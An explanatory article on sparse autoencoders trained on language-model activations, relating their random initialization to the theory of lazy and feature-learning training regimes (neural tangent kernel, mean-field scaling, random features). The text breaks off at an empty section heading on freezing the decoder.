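# Lazy versus feature-learning regimes in dictionary learning on neural activations

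## Sparse autoencoders and their random starting weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a landmark or an error in a piece of code. Like other neural networks, an SAE starts from random weights, so before training its dictionary is usually a list of random directions. Researchers usually assume that training turns these into directions that the larger network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) casts doubt on that assumption, partly by showing that SAEs with one half frozen at random values come close to fully trained ones on some standard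 tests.

### Activations, superposition and directions

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a vector of numbers, called its activation. Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 26 layers. Korznikov and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 12, from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Each token's activation there has 2,304 numbers.

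Interpreting such a vector one number, or one neuron, at a time works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

People therefore look for directions instead, and two hypotheses lie behind the search. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out both. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by using directions that are almost but not exactly perpendicular. Put together, they describe an activation $x$ as

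$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j,$$

where each $f_j$ is a model feature, a direction that the network uses for some concept, and $a_j$ is the strength of that concept on the current token. Most of the $a_j$ are zero on any one token.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. If small overlaps are allowed, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, but the directions interfere, so a reading along one picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the concepts' strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present with equal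 strength, the three vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is present. This kind of superposition works only when few concepts are active at once.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular concept directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions remain perpendicular.

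If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, finding those directions is an older problem called sparse dictionary learning. Principal component analysis, the standard way to extract directions from data, is unsuitable here because it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE can return many more. In the best-known result, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found, among many others, a hidden unit that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

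### What an SAE computes

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its hidden units are its latents, and there are $m$ of them, usually far more than the $n$ dimensions of the activation. The encoder turns an activation into latent values and the decoder turns those back into an activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, which sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and the two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. (Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding.) Each latent $j$ has an encoder vector, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder vector and offset largely determine which inputs make the latent fire. The decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Cunningham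 and colleagues used the same matrix for encoding and, transposed, for decoding, so each latent's two vectors were always the same. In most later SAEs they can differ, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

The original training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the latent values and so pushes them toward zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. However, halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A common remedy is to rescale each decoder column to length one after every training step. Only the direction of each column can then vary, so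 dictionaries are compared by the angles between their columns.

The four activation functions in common use enforce sparsity differently:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to keep most latents off, which also shrinks the values of the latents that stay on.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty.
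- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $k \times B$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that some inputs get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) brought to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and passes anything above it unchanged. A penalty on the number of active latents replaces L1.

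After training, BatchTopK switches to a single fixed threshold, estimated during training or from sample batches, so that the latents active on one input do not depend on the rest of the batch. In one SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 across inputs. Both of the newer threshold methods are widely used. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE in its experiments.

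These losses reward accurate reconstruction from few latents. None directly rewards interpretable directions, which are supposed to emerge as a by-product.

### Size, sparsity and reconstruction

Most papers describe an SAE with three numbers. The running example will be the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The expansion factor $m/n$ is the dictionary size divided by the activation dimension. Their dictionaries have 73,728 latents for 2,304-dimensional activations, an expansion factor of 32. The encoder and decoder matrices each have about 170 million weights.

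L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. In the example it is 160, or roughly one latent in 460.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE in the example scores 0.85.

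High explained variance does not show that an SAE has found the model's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its latents densely covered the space. It would have a latent for every possible activation, so its latents would provide no information about structure. Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, but the example shows that a larger dictionary can improve reconstruction without finding any model features. Scores are best compared at the same dictionary size and L0.

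### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" causes much confusion in this subject. In interpretability research, it means a model feature, which is a direction that the studied network is thought to use for a concept. Model features would exist in the language model even if nobody had trained an SAE on its activations.

In the theory of neural network training, a feature is a function of the input that a hidden layer computes. In an SAE, each feature maps an activation $x$ to the value $z_j$ of one latent, so even an SAE with random weights has features in this sense. In the same theory, "feature learning" means that these functions change substantially during training. They could do so and still not match anything that the language model uses.

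Many papers also call the SAE's hidden units "features". Templeton and colleagues, for example, describe an SAE with 34 million features, about 65% of which never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. "Latent" is a safer word because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the method is meant to establish whether a latent corresponds to a model feature, and the name should not assume that it does.

### Where the weights start

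Sparse autoencoders start with random weights because nobody knows the model's features before training. The randomness also makes the latents differ from one another, since two latents with identical weights would ordinarily receive identical updates and stay identical.

Gao and colleagues describe a typical initialization. They draw each decoder direction uniformly at random from the sphere of unit vectors, so no direction is more likely than any other. This is called isotropic initialization. They then point each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, so the encoder matrix starts as the decoder's transpose, up to scale. At the first step, each latent therefore responds most strongly to activations that lie along its own decoder direction. Training then updates the encoder and decoder as separate parameters.

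The matched start helps prevent dead latents. A latent that stops firing gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. When they used the matched start and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The matched start also lowered the reconstruction error substantially.

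Some random initializations use the data. Covariance initialization, for example, reflects how activations vary much more along some directions than others. Korznikov and colleagues estimate the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens, draw random vectors with that covariance and scale them to length one. Stevens goes further in *Training SAEs*, a set of practitioner's notes, and recommends a method that Anthropic has also suggested. Each starting vector is a blend of random noise and a real activation with the mean subtracted, and Anthropic suggests a weight of 0.8 on the activation. A dictionary that begins this way already contains a lot of information about the data before training.

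Gao and colleagues note that in the limit of infinite width, a TopK SAE with their random starting weights is optimal before any training. They add that this effect appears very slowly as the dictionary grows and is unlikely to matter much at realistic sizes. Still, how much the starting weights contribute depends on the size of the dictionary.

### How close random directions come by chance

Researchers use cosine similarity to tell whether a direction has moved or matches another direction. For vectors $u$ and $v$, it is $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

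In 2,304 dimensions, unlike in two or three, two random directions $u$ and $v$ are almost always close to perpendicular. If we turn the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the unit vector $v$. The squares of all 2,304 coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/2,304 on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees.

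A dictionary offers many chances to do better than that. Take any fixed direction, say a model feature, and look for the closest of $m$ random directions. Korznikov and colleagues use a standard bound: the probability that one random direction has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the fixed one is at most $e^{-n\tau^2/2}$. Multiplied by $m$, this bounds the expected number of dictionary directions that come so close. Setting the product equal to 1 and solving for $\tau$ gives

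$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 11.2}{2304}} \approx 0.099.$$

The formula gives a slight overestimate because the bound is loose. The best match among 73,728 random directions should have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. This is the chance level for matching, and it also applies when comparing the dictionaries of two SAEs that started from different random weights.

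The chance level depends far more on the dimension than on the size of the dictionary. Doubling the number of latents raises the formula's value only from 0.099 to 0.102, but in a small synthetic test with 100 dimensions and 3,200 directions, the formula gives 0.40. A cosine that would be remarkable in Gemma-2-2B may therefore be due to chance in the synthetic test. The formula also assumes isotropic directions. Directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations concentrate where the data vary most, so their cosines with one another are typically larger than 0.02.

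By the same bound, the probability that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given model feature is below $10^{-315}$. An isotropic random start therefore does not contain the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, or anything near it. But people seldom judge a latent by its direction. They read the passages on which it fires and name it after what those passages have in common. A latent could pass that test even if its decoder direction had barely moved from its random starting point, so the test may not show whether training found the direction or the random start supplied it.

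## What "lazy" and "feature learning" mean in the theory of training

Since about 2018, theorists of neural networks have asked how much of a trained network was already present in its random starting weights. They distinguish two regimes. In the lazy regime, a network behaves throughout training like a linear approximation fixed by its starting weights. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the functions its hidden units compute change substantially. Most of this work is about networks that learn to predict a number $y$ from an input $x$, a simpler task than an SAE's.

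### The linear approximation and the tangent kernel

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's output on input $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights and $\theta_0$ is their starting value. For small changes in the weights,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though usually not in $x$. Every smooth network follows this approximation for its first few training steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the real network and its linear approximation take nearly the same path until training stops.

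Suppose the network takes one gradient step on a single example $x'$, where its output is too high by $r$. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the weights by $-\eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta f(x')$. At any other input $x$, the output then changes by about $-\eta\, r\, K(x,x')$, where

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

This function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much training on $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers of a suitably scaled network grow infinitely wide, the initial kernel approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant during training, so the labels don't affect it.

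A constant kernel makes training easy to solve. Let $r$ now be the vector of errors on all the training examples, and let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between them. For squared error and very small steps, the errors follow

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

The part of the error along each eigenvector of $K$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that ordinary least squares obeys the same equation, with the data matrix in place of the network's starting gradients. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the errors go to zero and the network ends at

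$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^{\top} K^{-1}(y - y_0).$$

Here $f_0$ is the function before training, $y_0$ lists its outputs on the training examples, and $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and those examples. This is kernel regression. Each prediction is the starting output plus a weighted sum of corrections, with weights computed from a similarity measure that stays fixed during training.

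In the infinite-width limit, the random seed affects this solution only through $f_0$. Two runs with different seeds agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere. In some of their experiments, Chizat and colleagues make the second half of the hidden units a copy of the first half with opposite output weights, so the network's output starts at exactly zero. In the limit, all runs initialized this way reach the same function, though their hidden weights differ.

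Real networks approach the limit gradually as their width increases. When Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps, the kernel grew noticeably with 500 units per layer and stayed almost fixed with 10,000.

### A two-layer network, step by step

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units shows why width has this effect:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

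If we draw each output weight $v_j$ and each coordinate of each hidden vector $w_j$ from a standard normal distribution, and $x$ has length one, then $w_j\cdot x is typically about 1 in size. The $m$ terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt{m}$ and the output is of order one.

The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_j} = \frac{\sigma(w_j\cdot x)}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j} = \frac{v_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

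Both are of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a gradient step with a fixed learning rate moves each weight by order $1/\sqrt{m}$. The change in the output is the sum over weights of gradient times movement. Each unit contributes order $1/m$, and on the training example all the contributions have the same sign, so together the $m$ units change the output by order one. With 10,000 hidden units, for example, each output weight moves by about 0.01 and changes the output by about 0.0001, so all 10,000 movements together correct an error of about 1.

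The kernel of this network has two parts:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x') \;+\; \frac{x\cdot x'}{m}\sum_j v_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

The first part comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden ones. If $\sigma$ is smooth and every weight moves by order $1/\sqrt{m}$, every term in these averages also changes by about that much. The kernel therefore changes by around 1% in a network with 10,000 units, and by less in a wider one. Jacot and colleagues prove the same rate for deeper networks.

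For ReLU units, Chizat and colleagues give the infinite-width kernel explicitly. For inputs of length one at an angle $\varphi$ (in radians), with the starting weights used here, their formulas add up to

$$K = \frac{2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, about 0.47 for inputs 60 degrees apart, about 0.16 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones. A step that raises the output at $x$ by 1 raises it by 0.16 at every perpendicular input, whatever the task. Even if only one of a hundred input coordinates matters for predicting $y$, the kernel treats all hundred alike throughout training.

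### The scale factor

Chizat and colleagues make training lazy without extreme width by multiplying the network's output by a factor $\alpha$. They also divide the loss by $\alpha^2$ to keep the speed of training comparable. Multiplying by $\alpha$ makes the output $\alpha$ times as sensitive to the weights, so the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to fit the same data. If the output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move by order $1/\alpha$ and stay within order $1/\alpha^2$ of the path they would follow under the linear approximation.

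A network with two weights, $p$ and $q$, shows this. Both weights start at 1, the output is $\alpha(pq - 1)$, and the target is 1. Training ends when $pq = 1 + 1/\alpha$, and by symmetry $p = q = \sqrt{1 + 1/\alpha}$. The tangent kernel is $\alpha^2(p^2 + q^2)$. With $\alpha = 1$, each weight grows by 41% and the kernel doubles. With $\alpha = 100$, each weight grows by 0.5% and the kernel by 1%, so the network is lazy even though it is no wider.

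For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \lVert f_0 - y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2 f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert^2} \ll 1.$$

The first factor is the distance from the starting output to the target. $Df$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights at the start, and $D^2 f$ is the second derivative, which measures how quickly $Df$ changes as the weights move. When $\kappa$ is small, the loss can fall a long way before $Df$ changes noticeably. In the two-weight example, $\kappa$ is $1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.5 for the first network and 0.005 for the second. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a run with a large $\kappa$ may still be lazy.

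Large starting weights have the same effect as a large $\alpha$. In a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, multiplying every starting weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^2$, so a large $\lambda$ makes training lazy as long as the starting output stays small. Chizat and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. From small starting weights, the learner's units moved until they pointed along the teacher's three directions. From large starting weights, the learner fitted the training data about as well, but its units barely moved and did not line up with those directions. In a 100-dimensional version, the error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation.

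Laziness also depends on how long training lasts. Chizat and colleagues prove a general bound for squared error that grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run that is lazy for a thousand steps may not stay lazy for a million. When a network has too few weights to fit all its data, as is usual for an SAE, a lazy run can settle in a local minimum near its starting point even though there are better solutions further away.

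### Scalings under which hidden units change

In mean-field scaling, the two-layer network divides its output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$, and its learning rate grows in proportion to $m$ to compensate. The output still changes by order one, but now each weight does too, however wide the network is.

| | Output divided by $\sqrt{m}$ | Output divided by $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to $m$ |
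| Output at the start | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Movement of each weight | order $1/\sqrt{m}$ | order 1 |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Relative change in the kernel | order $1/\sqrt{m}$ | order 1 |

The name "mean-field" comes from physics. With infinitely many hidden units, theorists track the density of units across the space of possible weights, much as physicists track the density of a gas instead of its individual molecules. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on the teacher task in 100 dimensions. As the learner became wider, its test error worsened with the $1/\sqrt{m}$ factor but stayed close to zero with $1/m$.

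Deep networks have many more possible scalings. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study a family of scalings in which the multiplier on each layer, the size of its starting weights and the learning rate are all powers of the width. Some of these scalings make the network blow up during training, and others keep it from learning anything. They prove that every other scaling in the family has an infinite-width limit in which either the activations in the last hidden layer change during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

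The standard scaling, the default in PyTorch, leads to the kernel regime in the infinite-width limit. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/\text{width}$ to keep training from blowing up, and the hidden layers then stop changing in the limit. Yang and Hu propose a modification, the maximal update parameterization (µP), that lets every layer change as much as it can without blowing up. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to mean-field scaling. Yang and Hu compared the kernel and feature-learning limits on word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns to assign to words. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but formed separate groups for cities and states in the feature-learning limit.

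Yang and Hu note that finite networks with standard scaling do learn features, so networks with default settings are not necessarily lazy in practice. The theorem applies to infinite width and assumes that training time does not grow with the width. Real runs can fall anywhere between the two limits.

The size of the starting weights can also determine what kind of solution training finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyze networks simple enough to solve completely. In the simplest, the output is linear in the input, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, $\beta_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2$. Suppose there are two coefficients, both starting at zero, and the data require only that $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this. From very large starting weights, gradient descent ends near $(0.4,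 0.8)$, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. From very small ones, in the rich regime, it ends near $(0, 1)$, a sparse solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

### Random features

A random-features model keeps the hidden vectors $w_j$ at their random starting values and trains only the output weights $v_j$. Rahimi and Recht introduced the method in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to approximate kernel methods with less computation. It is easy to confuse with lazy training but differs from it in two ways.

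Random-features models are exactly linear in their trained output weights, so their kernel stays constant at any width, however far those weights move. A lazy network is only approximately linear in its weights, and only while they stay near their initial values.

The other difference is that a lazy network trains its hidden weights. Each weight moves very little, but together they supply the second part of the two-part kernel above. For a ReLU network, that part is half of the kernel's value when the two inputs are identical. As Zhao puts it, lazy training can use a richer kernel than random features, but it still relies on features that do not change.

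With enough random features, a model of this kind can approximate any continuous function, but it may need a very large number of them. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), Yehudai and Shamir prove that, for normally distributed inputs, random features cannot learn even a single ReLU unit unless the number of features, or the size of the output weights, grows exponentially with the input dimension. Ordinary gradient descent can learn a single unit easily. Random features fail because even the closest of many random directions is far from the target's, as the chance level for matching shows, and the model cannot adjust it.

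Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues worked out how much of a target function a given number of features can capture in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension* (2019). Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $n$ dimensions. If the number of hidden units lies well between $n^{\ell}$ and $n^{\ell+1}$, random features capture only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can express. The linear approximation of a full network captures one degree more. In 100 dimensions, a model with around a thousand random features therefore learns little beyond a linear fit, while a lazy network of the same width can also learn pairwise products of the inputs. Both this theorem and Yehudai and Shamir's assume inputs with no preferred directions. Real data have a lot of structure, which can make the task easier.

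An experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows how large the differences can be on real data. They trained two widened networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in the ordinary way and with $\alpha = 10^7$, and compared the results with a published random-features method.

| Model | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
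| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |

The lazy networks did badly even on the images they trained on. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a kernel with many very small eigenvalues, because the error along the corresponding eigenvectors hardly shrinks in any practical training time. So the gap partly reflects slow training, not just poor features. More surprisingly, a model with random, untrained hidden features came within about seven percentage points of the best trained network, so a good score is weak evidence that a model has learned its features.

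### Whether infinitely wide lazy networks learn features

Some researchers dispute the claim that lazy networks learn no features. Jacot and colleagues noted that each hidden activation changes less as the width grows, but the number of units also grows, and their collective effect on the output remains significant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) develops this into an argument that the contrast between lazy and feature-learning regimes is too simple.

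They measure how the last hidden layer relates two inputs by the inner product $h(x)\cdot h(x')$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's vector of activations. They prove that this inner product changes during training, and that with probability one it does not become constant as the layer grows wider. The change depends on the tangent kernel between the two inputs and the training data. In this statistical sense, the layer as a whole learns something about which inputs belong together. They also criticize the word-embedding experiment because its network had a single hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function. The input vectors for different words were also orthogonal, so the hidden layer began with no similarities between words and could not acquire any in the kernel limit.

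With $m$ units of order-one activation, the inner product of $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ typically starts at order $m$. Each activation changes by order $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the inner product changes by order one in total, which is a fraction of order $1/m$ of its starting value. The cosine similarity between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ is therefore constant in the limit. This agrees with a footnote in which Jacot and colleagues say that the covariance of the hidden layer's inputs stays the same.

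St-Arnaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a word task and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. When the width increased from 10,000 to 30,000, the total movement rose from 4.9 to 10.6. The largest movement of any single unit also rose, from about 0.096 to 0.138, whereas the theory of the limit predicts a fall of roughly 40%. The experiment does not settle the matter, because these networks were evidently not yet behaving as the theory predicts.

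Even if the argument is right, it applies only to the layer as a whole. Someone who examines hidden units one at a time, as people do with an SAE's latents, would find that each does almost exactly what it did before training.

### Runs that begin lazy and turn rich

A training run can start in the lazy regime and move to the feature-learning regime. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, use this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. They trained two-layer networks on a polynomial target with plain gradient descent. At first the network came close to the kernel-regression solution for its starting kernel, so anyone checking the kernel at this stage would have classified the run as lazy. That solution fitted the training data but generalized poorly,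 because the starting kernel was badly matched to the target. The hidden units kept changing slowly, and the error on new data fell once they had adapted to the task. Raising the output scale, which makes the start lazier, lengthened the delay.

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tracked the tangent kernel through grokking in a network with 512 hidden units that learned to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 29. Such networks are known to represent $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines of various frequencies and combine these into waves in $a + b$. After training, the leading eigenvectors of the kernel fell into two blocks. The first lined up with the waves in $a$ and in $b$, and the second with the waves in $a + b$ and $a - b$. The overlap between the second block and the $a + b$ waves was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

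The two blocks had different histories. The second was barely aligned with the sum waves at the start, and its alignment rose fastest around the onset of grokking. The first was aligned before any training, as a consequence of the kernel's structure. The kernel clearly changed, so the run was not lazy, but half of what looks like learned structure at the end was there at the beginning. (The experiment does not show whether the run started in the lazy regime, as Kumar and colleagues' account would suggest.)

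### Four properties that can come apart

In a very wide network with $1/\sqrt{m}$ scaling, each weight moves little, the kernel stays constant, each hidden unit keeps computing its initial function, and the random seed determines what that function is. Because these four properties appear together in the best-known case, people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest, but in other settings some can hold without the others.

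**The tangent kernel can stay constant even when the weights move far.** In a random-features model, the output weights can move any distance without changing the kernel. The kernel can also stay constant when the hidden units change. It is a sum over units, so if two units exchanged all their weights, each would compute a different function but the sum would be the same. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021), following Yang and Hu, similarly defines feature learning in each layer of a deep network separately from the evolution of that layer's kernel.

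**A small change in weights can still change what a hidden unit computes.** Suppose a ReLU unit has 10,000 input weights, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and receives an input whose coordinates are all 0.01. The random signs mostly cancel, so $w\cdot x$ is typically about 1 in size. Adding 0.01 to every weight leaves the new weight vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.99995 to the old one, but raises $w\cdot x$ by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. A unit that was off for this input may now be on. If every hidden unit changed in this way, the first part of the kernel at $x$ would rise from 0.5 to about 1.9, so the kernel would not be constant either. The usual infinite-width theory excludes such cases because it holds the input dimension fixed while the hidden layer grows. With thousands of input dimensions, a high cosine similarity between starting and final weights is weak evidence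 that a unit still computes the same function.

**Dependence on the seed is compatible with either regime.** Lin also studied a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, on the addition task. It learns waves at only a few frequencies, and the seed determines which ones. In one run they were frequencies 1 and 12. The network learned these features even though they depend on the seed. By contrast, an infinitely wide lazy network whose output starts at zero reaches the same function from every seed, although training barely changes its randomly drawn hidden units.

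In that last example, two runs with different seeds have identical outputs but unrelated hidden units, so the seed matters only if one compares the hidden units. For most networks only the outputs matter, but people train an SAE to obtain its hidden units.

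## How the two regimes apply to a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network trained to reproduce its input, so the definitions of the two regimes apply to it. The "features" in those definitions are what the encoder computes. The decoder holds the dictionary, the directions that people hope are features of the model being studied. The encoder could learn new features while the dictionary stays fixed, or keep its random initial features while the dictionary changes greatly.

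### The tangent kernel of an SAE

Let $A(x)$ be the set of latents active on a token $x$, and let $w_j$ be latent $j$'s encoder vector. For an active latent, $z_j(x)$ is $w_j \cdot x$ plus an offset. Differentiating the reconstruction with respect to every $d_j$, $w_j$ and encoder offset gives the tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \Big(\sum_j z_j(x)\,z_j(x')\Big) I \;+\; (1 + x\cdot x')\sum_{j \in A(x)\cap A(x')} d_j d_j^{\top}.$$

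The output has $n$ numbers, so $K$ is an $n \times n$ matrix for each pair of tokens. The first part of $K$ comes from training the decoder and the second from training the encoder. The decoder offset adds only a constant. *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2019) derives the same two parts for a ReLU autoencoder with no limit on how many units are active.

The first part contains no decoder directions. If the encoder learns to make latents fire on different tokens, both parts change, even if every decoder column stays where it started. The cosine similarity between a decoder column and its starting value therefore cannot establish that an SAE is lazy. Korznikov and colleagues base their case for lazy training on this similarity. A direct test would compute both parts for a few thousand pairs of tokens at the start of training and at later checkpoints. It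 needs only the latent values, the active sets and the decoder columns.

### Freezing the encoder

With the encoder frozen, an SAE is a random-features model with 2,304 outputs, so its kernel stays constant however far the decoder columns move. Nguyen and colleagues describe this case as ordinary kernel regression. TopK makes no difference here, because the choice of active latents depends only on the encoder. Training heads for the least-squares solution

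$$W_{\text{dec}} = \mathbb{E}[x z^{\top}]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z z^{\top}]\big)^{-1},$$

and no poor local minimum can trap it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the loss is convex in the decoder for any fixed encoder, using an approximation that treats each model feature as if it appeared alone.

The frozen-encoder SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues almost fit this description, but training also adjusts the thresholds at which latents fire. Fixing every decoder column at unit length would be another departure, because least squares requires both the length and the direction of each column to be free to vary.

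In the least-squares solution, each decoder column is roughly a weighted average of the activations on which its latent fires, corrected for the other latents active at the same time. A column can therefore rotate far from its random initialization and carry a lot of information about the data while its latent keeps firing on the same arbitrary set of tokens. So large decoder movement does not prove feature learning.

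Random features can easily fit an autoencoder's target, because the target is the input $x$ itself, a linear function. If $w$ has standard normal coordinates, the average of $\sigma(w\cdot x)\,w$ for a ReLU is exactly $x/2$. An autoencoder that uses the same random vectors in its encoder and decoder therefore nearly reproduces its input before any training. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ hidden units for an error of $\varepsilon$. With normal weights, the squared error is about $2n/m$ of the input's squared length, or 6% at an expansion factor of 32, so an SAE this wide would have little to learn without the limit on L0. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, but it has only 160 latents active on every token, compared with about 37,000 in the untrained autoencoder.

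### Freezing the decoder

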